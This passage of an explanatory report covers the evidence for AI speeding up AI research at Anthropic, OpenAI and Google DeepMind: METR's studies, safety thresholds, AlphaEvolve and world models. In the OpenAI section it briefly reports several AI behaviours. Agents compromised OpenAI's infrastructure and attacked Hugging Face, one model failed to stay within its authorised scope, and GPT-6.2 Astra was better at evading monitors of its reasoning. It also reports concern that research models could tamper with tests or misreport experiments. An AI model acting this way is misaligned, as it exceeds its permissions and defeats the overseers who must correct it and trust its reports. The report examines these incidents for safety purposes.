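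The tools have improved a lot since then. METR started a second study in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original group, and over 800 tasks. AI cut the time by an estimated 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero, and METR thinks the true gain was probably larger. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for half of their tasks, and between 30% and 50% held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without it. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. Lower pay also discouraged people from taking part, and developers who ran several agents at once couldn't reliably report how long each task took.

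A controlled experiment needs people who will work without AI, and they get harder to find as AI gets more useful. Researchers therefore tend to fall back on surveys when the surveys most need checking. In METR's 2026 survey of AI users, the median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median increase in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times. METR had expected such a gap. AI may help someone finish a chart in a tenth of the time, but the chart may be worth little, and they might never have made it without AI.

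Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to avoid relying on self-reports by starting from the eightfold rise in code that Anthropic's engineers merge. Kwa (2026) calculates that if each line is as good and as concise as before, then under standard economic models coding agents alone must have more than doubled the researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree, and Kwa notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did. The estimate also depends heavily on the assumption about code quality, and it concerns researchers' output, not the rate at which models improve.

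### Better models or more of them

METR found that most of the acceleration comes from AI. Anthropic could be getting more research out of AI because each model is better, or because it runs many more copies of the same model. Dean Ball's objection about inference compute concerns this distinction and is consistent with METR's finding.

Running more agents and improving the agents have different consequences for recursive self-improvement. If a company runs ten times as many agents this year and their ability stays the same, research speeds up, but the company has to buy still more inference compute to get another increase next year. If the agents themselves improve, the same hardware produces more research, and the next model can add to that gain without the company buying ever more compute.

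In practice, the effects of better models and more inference compute are hard to separate. Companies run more agents partly because the agents have become worth running, so the growth in inference compute may be a result of better models. METR had data on Anthropic's spending on agents over time, which could help separate the two effects, but it doesn't say in its summary of conclusions how much of the acceleration came from each.

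METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would prevent further progress over the following 12 months, though its list did not include inference compute. METR isn't confident in this finding, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

### Progress on tasks that are easy to grade

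The AECI mostly measures verifiable tasks, so METR accepts that it may exaggerate real progress. For example, in work from 2025, METR gave an AI agent some of the real software tasks from the first developer study. The agent's code often passed all the tests but very rarely passed human review. A benchmark that relied only on the tests would have counted much of that code as a success.

The index can also miss progress. Rodriguez mentions METR's observation that AI's scores on mathematics haven't accelerated much, even though AI has begun to solve problems that defeated mathematicians for decades. METR says the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's effects in the real world, and that some growth rates have recently risen further. So the easy tasks limit what the estimate covers, but they don't clearly make it too high. METR is even less sure about broader tasks, such as choosing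 a research direction, where nobody can state precisely what success looks like.

### The dispute over redactions

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, defended the decision in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the evidence was commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. He added that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that Anthropic would keep reviewing the trade-off.

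His argument is strong for evidence that describes a method. If a particular way of using Claude has made training far more efficient, publishing it would help every competitor. The argument is weaker for measurements of the result, such as METR's more detailed estimates of the acceleration. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, an Associated Press story, reports that the redactions also limited how METR could present those estimates. A rival wouldn't obviously learn how to match Anthropic's speed just by knowing it, although a figure broken down by stage of training might show which stages to look at.

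METR acknowledges that the redactions make the public rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal for a subject this important, and that the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations even for people who have seen it. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, uses the redactions to answer Ord. He thinks the benchmark scores are just the only part of the analysis that Anthropic left in, not METR's main reason for believing in the doubling. METR does say that the redacted evidence made it take the result more seriously. That statement should carry some weight, since METR has a record of publishing results that disappoint AI enthusiasts, but Ord can't respond to evidence he hasn't seen. Mowshowitz particularly regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, because any forecast of further acceleration depends on it. He supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion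 that Congress subpoena the company.

Anthropic has since agreed to different terms for some of METR's work. In October, it gave six METR researchers access to its systems similar to what its own risk assessment teams have, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. The company gave up the right to block their publications and can ask them to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may also say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. McCandlish says the assessment of research speed began well before this arrangement and is separate from it. A future assessment under the new terms could reveal much more, unless Anthropic decides that the causes of its acceleration fall within the categories it can ask METR to remove.

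### From the February risk report to the August one

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, which assessed the risk from automated research partly through a survey of how staff used Claude Opus 4.6. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and question framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More seriously, Anthropic overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially long before it could do all of it.

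METR accepted the report's conclusion only because of evidence from elsewhere, including its own tests of the model and the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key area of research. It recommended a larger survey with more precise answers, and other measures that would give earlier warning.

The February argument left out partial acceleration, which had become the main point of disagreement by August. In its public risk report that month, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this report with a private version that METR also read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading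 indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

Both descriptions of 1.97 are accurate, but the measurements are so uncertain that a result just under two is no evidence that the true figure is below two. METR said publicly that the August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

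METR's later estimate that the overall pace had doubled doesn't settle whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold, which is twice the pace expected without significant help from AI. On METR's central figures, AI multiplied that expected pace by about 1.7. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, the overall pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the old one to cross the threshold, a figure within the range METR considers plausible.

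## OpenAI: from a research intern to an automated researcher

Like Anthropic, OpenAI publishes estimates of how much its AI speeds up its research, but it has also set itself deadlines. In October 2025, chief executive Sam Altman said the company aimed to build an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal and was making strong progress towards the second.

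OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't specify how often the system has to succeed or how much direction it may need.

OpenAI describes the automated researcher more loosely, as a system that works under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment, "enabling iterative improvements". It attaches no task length or success rate to this goal, so people will be able to dispute in March 2028 whether OpenAI has met it. The planned level of human supervision may also have changed. In October 2025, The Decoder described the 2028 system as a fully autonomous researcher that could run independent projects, but that was a journalist's summary, so the plan may have changed less than the wording suggests.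 The difference matters because an AI researcher that people supervise closely would be a form of AI-assisted improvement, while a fully autonomous one that worked on its own successor would come close to autonomous self-improvement.

### The evidence for the intern

OpenAI's evidence comes mostly from how its researchers use coding agents. By mid-August, the median researcher was using over $600 worth of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth of users used over $7,000. Across the research organisation, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. Until June, total agent time was below total human time.

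These figures measure effort, so both rise even when an agent works all night on a hopeless idea. Researchers who run experiments also ran more of them in August than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but OpenAI had acquired much more compute over that period.

OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work, using a classification from Epoch AI that runs from deciding what to study to communicating the results. Agents did more work in every category in August than in January, with notable growth in technical help and in monitoring training runs. High-level planning remained a tiny fraction of their output. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one team stopped holding them. The drop in attendance is a small but good piece of evidence because it reflects what researchers did rather than how productive they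 felt.

The most direct measure is how often the agents succeed. OpenAI had an AI system estimate how long each task would take a person and judge whether the agent had completed it, leaving out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. From January to July, success rates generally rose at several task lengths. But a person intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI counted a small correction the same as an idea that rescued the session, so the count doesn't show how much of the success was due to the agent.

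OpenAI's definition allows such help, and human interns need it too. The claim about tasks that take a few days is harder to assess, because eight hours is only one working day. OpenAI says agents need more steering as tasks get more complex, so people presumably have to step in more often on work that lasts several days.

### Days of work and a 15-minute horizon

In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, a September guest post on the blog Noahpinion, technology writer and novelist Ramez Naam used OpenAI's chart to estimate the longest tasks that AI agents can complete without human help at least 80% of the time. The estimate stayed near 15 minutes from January to July. Naam expects very fast progress but thinks the self-improvement loop would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

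The November update, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, helps to reconcile a 15-minute horizon with an intern that can do days of work. It gives success rates for unaided agents at two task lengths. From March to October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

METR calculates time horizons by assuming that the odds of success (successes per failure) change by a constant factor each time a task doubles in length. Under the same assumption, OpenAI's results at two task lengths give a rough estimate of the length at which agents would succeed 80% of the time. In March, the odds were 23 to 77 for the shorter tasks and 13 to 87 for the longer ones, so doubling the length halved the odds. In October, doubling the length reduced the odds by only about a third. The estimate for each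 month comes from extending its curve back to shorter tasks until the odds reach four to one, which is an 80% success rate.

| Agents working without help | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 10 minutes |
| Implied 80% time horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

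The last two rows are rough, since each curve has only two points and the 80% estimates lie far outside the range those points cover. But they show that success on long tasks can double while the 80% horizon hardly moves. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also from November, puts OpenAI's 80% horizon at 16 minutes. The exact match is partly luck, because Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for faulty tools and ambiguous or impossible requests.

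Those allowances suggest why the 80% horizon rises so slowly. Even a ten-minute task can fail if the researcher's instruction is vague, and a more capable agent may still be unable to guess what the researcher meant. If enough short tasks fail for reasons like this, agents can get much better at long tasks without reaching 80% on short ones.

The value of an unreliable agent depends on how easily someone can check its work. An agent that succeeds 46% of the time is very useful if a program can test its results in seconds, because the researcher can discard the failures. If checking takes as long as doing the task, the researcher may be better off without the agent. Reliability matters even more without a person to catch mistakes. An agent that succeeds at each step 80% of the time completes a ten-step project only about 11% of the time. Naam's measure is therefore more relevant to the 2028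 goal than to the one OpenAI says it has already reached.

Naam also argues that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do in real research. A time horizon estimated from capability scores is 33 times as long as his figure for OpenAI. Part of the gap arises because METR measures how long a task takes a generally skilled programmer, while Naam notes that an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster. If experts were ten times faster, a gap of just over threefold would remain.

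Changes in what people ask agents to do also complicate the comparison over time. Researchers may give better agents harder work, which would lower the measured success rate. They may also learn to avoid tasks that agents fail at, which would raise the rate. OpenAI acknowledges that changes in delegation could explain part of the improvement since March. Giving each new model the same set of tasks would avoid this problem, but the data would lose some of the messiness that makes it valuable.

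### Who has the ideas

Agents are much better at some parts of research than others. In the November data, they succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved code for the software that runs finished models. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the update, gives a success rate of 29% for building the environments in which OpenAI trains and tests models. So agents often fail at engineering that the next model needs, as well as at choosing what to study.

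OpenAI also asked its researchers who came up with the central ideas for two recent models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports that pre-training researchers credited people with every central idea for GPT-6 Astra, September's flagship model. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said Codex had found key insights. Another had the main idea himself, but it worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

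This evidence depends on people's memory of who thought of what, and people tend to remember their own part best. Even so, the change within pre-training matters because choosing and developing ideas was also the hardest part of the work for AI in Anthropic's tests. One OpenAI researcher said he had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long. Others complained of poor-quality output that someone had to review closely before using it at scale.

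The update also reports that OpenAI asked 101 research staff what their team would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, a more useful question than how much faster they feel. The median answer was 40% of the team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. If a team's output is proportional to its size, 60% of the people with agents would produce as much as the whole team without them, so agents would multiply output per person by about 1.7. That is well below the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in March, although the companies asked about different tools and teams. OpenAI's staff were also answering a hypothetical question.

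OpenAI's models have changed less than its use of agents. According to the Russian report, OpenAI's frontier has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's own version of the ECI, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. That is 17% faster, though the two figures cover different periods and use different versions of the index. Agent time per researcher, by contrast, rose elevenfold between May and October.

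### High and Critical self-improvement

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which capabilities require which safeguards, and AI self-improvement is one of the categories. The April 2025 edition sets two thresholds for it.

A model is *High* if, compared with how OpenAI's researchers worked in 2024, it helps them as much as giving each one a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. OpenAI then has to apply its High standard of security controls.

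OpenAI classes a model as *Critical* if it can fully automate AI research. The early sign is an agent that surpasses human research scientists. The later sign is a full generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, at a pace OpenAI can sustain for several months. If either sign appears, OpenAI has to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard.

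OpenAI's Critical threshold requires a far greater speedup than Anthropic's, which requires only a doubling of the pace. But Anthropic doesn't have to stop when it meets its threshold. OpenAI's rule may also change. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reported in August that the company would rewrite the framework.

OpenAI reported that none of its earlier GPT-5.6 models reached High in self-improvement. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November and quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, rates GPT-6.2 Astra as High and calls it the first such model that OpenAI is "deploying externally". That wording leaves open whether an unreleased model reached High earlier. GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model, falls short of High. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports the same ratings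 for Astra and Sol.

OpenAI mainly tested the model on five tasks: finding out why a real research experiment failed, writing a small program that runs faster on an OpenAI chip, shortening the training of a small language model, improving a trained model within a fixed budget, and building a model that makes accurate predictions from competition data. Each task has a known answer or a score, so the results give little evidence of whether the model can choose a worthwhile question. Mowshowitz thinks the tests are good enough when OpenAI combines them with its experience of using the model.

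One survey question closely matches the High threshold. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 researchers would rather work with OpenAI's latest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. The sample is small, and the researchers knew which answer favored their employer, but such a lopsided result would be hard to explain if the model were much less useful than an engineer.

OpenAI worries that a model doing research could damage work that later decisions depend on. It could alter test results, produce bad training data or give a misleading account of an experiment, and the damage might look like ordinary work. Monitoring is supposed to catch this, but Mowshowitz points out that in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its written reasoning.

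The Critical threshold creates a problem for the 2028 goal. An automated researcher that works at human level under close supervision might stay below the threshold, but one that surpasses human scientists would cross it. OpenAI would then have to stop development unless it had already specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI wrote in September that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI". It sees benefits in automated research, including cheaper AI and help with safety work, but said these do "not mean that rapid RSI is necessarily an outcome we should pursue". In November it added that its reports on RSI don't signal an intention to pursue full RSI.

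These statements don't rule out a slower kind of RSI, and OpenAI also calls progress towards "aligned RSI" important for its mission. Kumari reports in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* that Pachocki strongly expects the current pace of progress to lead to RSI and argues that development should go only as fast as confidence in safety allows. OpenAI hasn't said how much confidence would be enough for the automated researcher.

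### Pauses and the compute they freed

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it uses for training because it had discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It calls this the Hugging Face incident, after the AI company the agents had also attacked. It then restored the service with much tighter restrictions. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The compute used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted their work. Until 6 August, tests of the new protections accounted for most of the processor use in experiments on the Astra class of models.

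OpenAI then tightened the restrictions on Astra itself. On 7 August, preliminary tests suggested that the model might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, a separate category in the framework. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused any Astra work that didn't meet the new security requirements. In the training workloads OpenAI analysed, the number of processors assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week, but the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the decline.

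Those percentages imply that Astra-class models had used about a quarter of the processors in these workloads, but that total use fell by only about 2% because researchers found other uses for the compute. A restriction on one class of models can therefore greatly slow work on that class while barely reducing the amount of research a company does. Researchers presumably preferred to use the processors on Astra, but whatever they learned on other models could still help them build later ones.

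OpenAI declared the intern goal met on time despite the summer's pauses. In September it still gave March 2028 as its date for the automated researcher, the same week Pachocki called for a voluntary slowdown (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

The Associated Press reported another pause in training OpenAI's latest models in late September. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. If it replaced GPT-6.1 Astra, customers waited less than seven weeks longer than planned for an improved Astra.

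Researchers' use of agents kept growing during this period. The median researcher used $1,500 of inference a day in September and $2,400 in October. Some of that rise may be a recovery from the September pause, but both figures are well above August's. The documented time that staff spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% from January to September, partly because OpenAI hired people and partly because existing researchers moved from other work.

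OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the company's current rules. OpenAI considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. OpenAI says its new requirements slow down releases. The review before internal use matters most for the 2028 goal, because a model can't help OpenAI's researchers with their practical work until it passes.

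## Google DeepMind: self-improvement and world models together

Google DeepMind, which makes Google's Gemini models, pursues two approaches that other developers treat as rivals. It uses its models to help build their successors, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, and it also develops world models and models that control robots. It was early to publish self-improvement results, including a system that was already making Gemini's training slightly faster in 2025. But it reports less acceleration than Anthropic or OpenAI.

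### AlphaEvolve as an algorithm

That system is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. It searches for better programs through a process that *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares to natural selection. A language model generates the mutations, and an automatic test determines which programs survive.

A person first describes the problem and supplies a starting program, which *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) says is typically a naive solution. The person also supplies an evaluator, which is code that gives any candidate program a score. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

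1. It picks some of the better programs from its database.
2. It puts them into a prompt and asks a language model to change them.
3. It runs each new program, and the evaluator scores it.
4. It adds the correct programs with the best scores to the database.

If AlphaEvolve always built on its current best program, its database would soon fill with variations on one idea. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes two ways to avoid this. AlphaEvolve can run several separate populations, called islands, or it can keep the best program of each kind, such as the best short one and the best long one. A mediocre program that works differently can then stay in the database, where it may lead to an excellent one several edits later.

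The language model does not learn during the search, although the examples it is given improve as the database improves. AlphaEvolve improves Gemini only if someone gives it a problem whose solution helps to train Gemini.

### What a 1% saving is worth

Google DeepMind gave AlphaEvolve such problems and published the results in 2025. One concerned the software that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine that has run out of memory can't take another job, even if half its processors are idle. AlphaEvolve found a short formula that matches jobs to machines and wastes less of this capacity. Google put the formula into use, and it recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources.

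AlphaEvolve also improved a kernel, a small program that performs one operation on a chip. This one multiplies large matrices, an operation used constantly in training Gemini. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide each multiplication into pieces, which made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

Judging by those two figures, the kernel took up only about a twentieth of the training time. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast takes about 19% less time, and 19% of a twentieth is roughly 1%. Even an infinitely fast kernel would have cut training time by only about 5%.

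Each of these is a one-time gain, even though Google benefits from the better scheduler every day. The gains compound only if each saving helps find the next one. That could happen here, because cheaper training can produce a better Gemini, which can then suggest better edits to AlphaEvolve. The system's developers pointed out this feedback in 2025, but described the gains as moderate and said each cycle took months.

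Suppose the first turn saves a share *g* of training time, and each later turn saves *r* times as much as the one before. If *r* is below one, the savings add up to roughly

*g* ÷ (1 − *r*)

With a first saving of 1% and *r* equal to one half, the total never exceeds 2%. If *r* is one, every turn saves another 1%, and it takes 69 turns to halve the training time. The loop speeds up from one turn to the next only if *r* is above one. The 2025 results each report a single improvement, so they can't be used to estimate *r*. Researchers could estimate it by giving a newer Gemini the code that an older one had already optimised and checking whether it saves more or less than the older one did.

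The 1% looks small beside the growth in hardware spending. The Decoder's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's next leap depends on building "much larger base models"* reports that Google's parent company, Alphabet, raised its 2026 investment plan in July from $180–190 billion to $195–205 billion, an increase of about 8%. Not all of that money pays for training.

Later work has widened AlphaEvolve's range of uses. In the 2025 mathematics paper, it matched the best known solutions to most of 67 problems and improved on several. In 2026, researchers adapted it to speed up a form of encryption on TPUs, Google's AI chips. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey of AI systems for research, also lists circuit design among AlphaEvolve's uses, so the method can contribute to the chip-design loop as well as the software loop.

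Other developers can build the same kind of system. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source version that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. Google's advantage probably lies more in what it can test, since few others have its chips, data centres or Gemini training code.

### Research that has no evaluator

AlphaEvolve works only on verifiable tasks, because it chooses solutions only by their score. The score also has to measure the right thing. For example, a scheduler scored only on how full it keeps the machines might delay urgent jobs, and AlphaEvolve would still keep it. Even for a verifiable task, writing the evaluator can be a research problem in itself. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* found that experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

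Each test also has to be quick and use little compute. If a search tries 10,000 programs and each test takes a minute, a hundred machines can finish in under two hours. The same search is impractical if each test requires training a large model for a month. Researchers can measure whether a new training method works at full scale, but not for 10,000 candidates. They use small models instead, and then have to judge whether the result will hold for a large one.

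Other parts of AI research have no obvious score. These include choosing which question to study, working out why a training run went wrong, and deciding whether a benchmark still measures what people care about.

### Practice worlds

World models could extend automatic testing to tasks in physical space. Google DeepMind's main ones are the Genie models. An ordinary video generator produces a finished clip, whereas Genie generates each moment in response to what the user does. In mathematical terms, it learns

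*p*(next image | images so far, action)

which is the probability of each possible next image, given what has happened and the action just taken. The first Genie, from 2024, learned this from videos of platform games that carried no record of which buttons the players had pressed. It had to infer the actions from how one frame differed from the next.

Google DeepMind introduced Genie 3 in August 2025. It generates a three-dimensional scene from a written description, and a person can move through the scene in real time at 24 frames per second. The scene stays consistent for a few minutes, so if someone paints a wall, turns away and looks back, the paint is usually still there. The model learned geometry and physics from video instead of having them programmed in, and it sometimes gets them wrong.

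An AI agent can take the person's place. Google DeepMind has tried this with SIMA, an agent for virtual worlds. SIMA receives an image and a goal, such as walking to a forklift, and chooses an action. Genie, which isn't given the goal, generates what happens next, and SIMA then chooses another action.

SIMA 2, a Google DeepMind agent from November 2025, is built on Gemini and learns partly from its own attempts. It first learns from human demonstrations. Gemini then sets it tasks and scores the results, and the next version of the agent trains on that experience. Google DeepMind reported that this self-improvement loop also worked in worlds generated by its world model, Genie, so self-improvement and world models can be combined in practice. In principle, such a system could produce both new environments and new tasks without a person designing each one.

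SIMA 2's loop resembles AlphaEvolve's, but its feedback is less reliable. AlphaEvolve's kernel has to produce correct answers on a real chip, whereas SIMA 2 practises in a world generated by Genie 3 and gets its score from Gemini. If Genie 3 generates a wall that the agent can walk through, or Gemini scores a failure as a success, the agent may learn something useless. Genie 3 also supports only a limited range of actions and has difficulty simulating several agents at once.

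### Gemini Robotics and Hassabis's case for world models

The Gemini Robotics models turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into a robot's movements. In the September 2025 version, one model plans the task and can look things up, while a second carries out each step. Robots are hard to train through practice because every attempt takes real time and may break something. In May 2025, Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and was then its chief executive, wrote an essay on building a "universal AI assistant". According to Search Engine Journal's *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call*, much of the essay concerned Genie worlds as training environments for robots.

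Moving through a generated warehouse is still much simpler than gripping a slippery object, which depends on forces that an image doesn't show. A more modest use of world models is to test robots rather than train them. In December 2025, Google DeepMind adapted its video generator, Veo, to predict how different versions of its robot model would perform. It compared the predictions with more than 1,600 trials on a real two-armed robot and found that the simulation could be used to identify the better versions. That gives robot researchers something closer to the easy-to-run evaluator that AlphaEvolve needs.

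Hassabis wanted to extend Gemini itself into a world model, unlike Yann LeCun, who rejects language models as a path to human-level AI. To plan in a new situation, a system has to predict what its actions would cause, and Hassabis thinks text alone teaches too little about how the physical world behaves.

He has also said that today's systems lack continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training ends. A researcher remembers last month's failed experiment and understands why it failed, whereas a language model can read notes about it, but its weights don't change until somebody trains it again. Recursive self-improvement partly makes up for this, since each new model can learn from the work of the last, but only as often as the company trains one.

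At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, in a discussion with Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Hassabis argued that coding and mathematics are easier to automate because their answers can be verified, while answers in natural science often have to wait for an experiment. He left open whether the self-improvement loop could close without people, and expected hardware and robotics to slow it down.

Hassabis no longer runs the laboratory from day to day. Google announced on 5 August that Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously DeepMind's chief technology officer, would take over. When Google announced its Gemini 4 Carbon model that autumn, Kavukcuoglu said its researchers and models were "working hand in hand to advance capabilities faster", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier*. Carbon came two weeks after Gemini 4 Argon became widely available, but a company can develop two models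 at the same time, so the short gap is weak evidence of how fast Google's research is going.

### Brin's treadmill and Pichai's end state

Google co-founder Sergey Brin has pushed hardest for self-improvement in public. In a round-table video about Argon that Google published on 14 October 2026, he pointed to the company's smaller Flash models as a sign that it was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill". He said researchers and the model now worked together on the next version. According to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), a Russian news report, he also said that Google would be a couple of models further on by the time people saw the video.

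Brin wants AI to do more than assist. Turing Post, citing a report by The Information, quotes a memo in which he called for Google to turn its models into "primary developers" and described the goal as "AI takeoff, or AI that can improve itself".

Chief executive Sundar Pichai sounded more cautious later that month. "We are pretty far from the end state of RSI," he said on the Big Technology podcast, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*. He described loops in which agents help researchers with parts of model development, and expected this collaboration to progress into 2027. His view is compatible with Brin's, because Brin's evidence is AI-assisted improvement, which Pichai says is already happening, while Pichai's "end state" is autonomous improvement.

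On Alphabet's earnings call of 28 October, Google told investors to expect rapid improvement because of RSI, Search Engine Journal reports. Pichai said that teams working on Chrome, advertising and search had used Argon to ship 35% more code with 30% fewer errors, according to Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*, and that he expected further acceleration over the next 12 months. Those teams make products, so their figures don't measure AI research. The drop in errors is more informative than the volume of code, but its size depends on how Google counts. If total errors fell by 30% while the code grew by 35%, errors per line almost halved. If the 30% is per line, total errors barely fell.

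Pichai expects Google's progress to depend on more than software. In July, he told investors that the next generation of frontier AI needed much larger base models, and that Google had to improve at coding. Computing power is also scarce. Big Technology's *Far from RSI?* reports that he said today's supply reflects decisions he made in 2024, and that everyone now wishes they had twice what they had planned for. Google gives up some cloud revenue to keep its researchers supplied. Pichai thinks some scarcity helps because it pushes researchers to find more efficient algorithms.

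### Google's thresholds and the Argon finding

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), in its April edition, sets two "critical capability levels" for AI that does AI research.

| Level | What the model has to do | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration level 1 | Contribute to AI development so that progress accelerates substantially from historical rates | Level 3 |
| Automation level 1 | Fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost | Level 4 |

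The security levels follow a scale from the research organisation RAND for protecting a model's weights from theft. Level 3 adds measures such as preventing any one person from accessing the weights without someone else's involvement, and level 4 isolates the weights further. Google recommends less protection at the acceleration level partly because it expects the speed-up to come from integrating models into how a company works, and stealing the weights wouldn't give a thief that integration.

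Neither definition is precise. Google doesn't say how much acceleration is "substantial", whereas Anthropic's threshold requires a doubling of the pace. "Any team" could mean that the model can replace whichever team Google picks, or just at least one. The first reading is far more demanding, since it includes the teams whose work is hardest for AI to do.

Google wouldn't have to stop development if a model reached either level. Before releasing the model or putting it to high-risk use inside the company, Google would have to show that the risk was acceptable through a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence. OpenAI, by contrast, would have to halt development at its Critical threshold.

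Argon reached neither level, according to its model card as cited by FutureSearch, a forecasting company. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI is automating some parts of the work. Google based the assessment partly on a survey of 12 senior staff, according to the Russian report, which also gives these figures:

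- AI writes more than 75% of DeepMind's production code, and people check every change before release.
- The share of code changes that staff delegate entirely to agents rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September.
- Argon solves about half the tasks in one of DeepMind's internal tests.
- People remain essential for choosing research directions, designing experiments and diagnosing problems in training.

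The last of these matches the limits of AlphaEvolve, since people still do the work that is hardest to score. The share of fully delegated changes is less than half the 26% of AI research that Anthropic says Claude leads, but Google's figure covers only changes to code, while Anthropic's covers many kinds of research work and includes tasks that a person supervises.

Google also tracks Gemini's progress with an index built from 92 tests. The index has risen by 0.118 points a month since 1 April 2026, about 30% faster than the earlier rate of 0.091. The difference isn't statistically significant, but half a year of data may be too little to detect a real 30% acceleration, so Google's research may still have sped up moderately. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributes to more investment and computing power rather than to help from AI.

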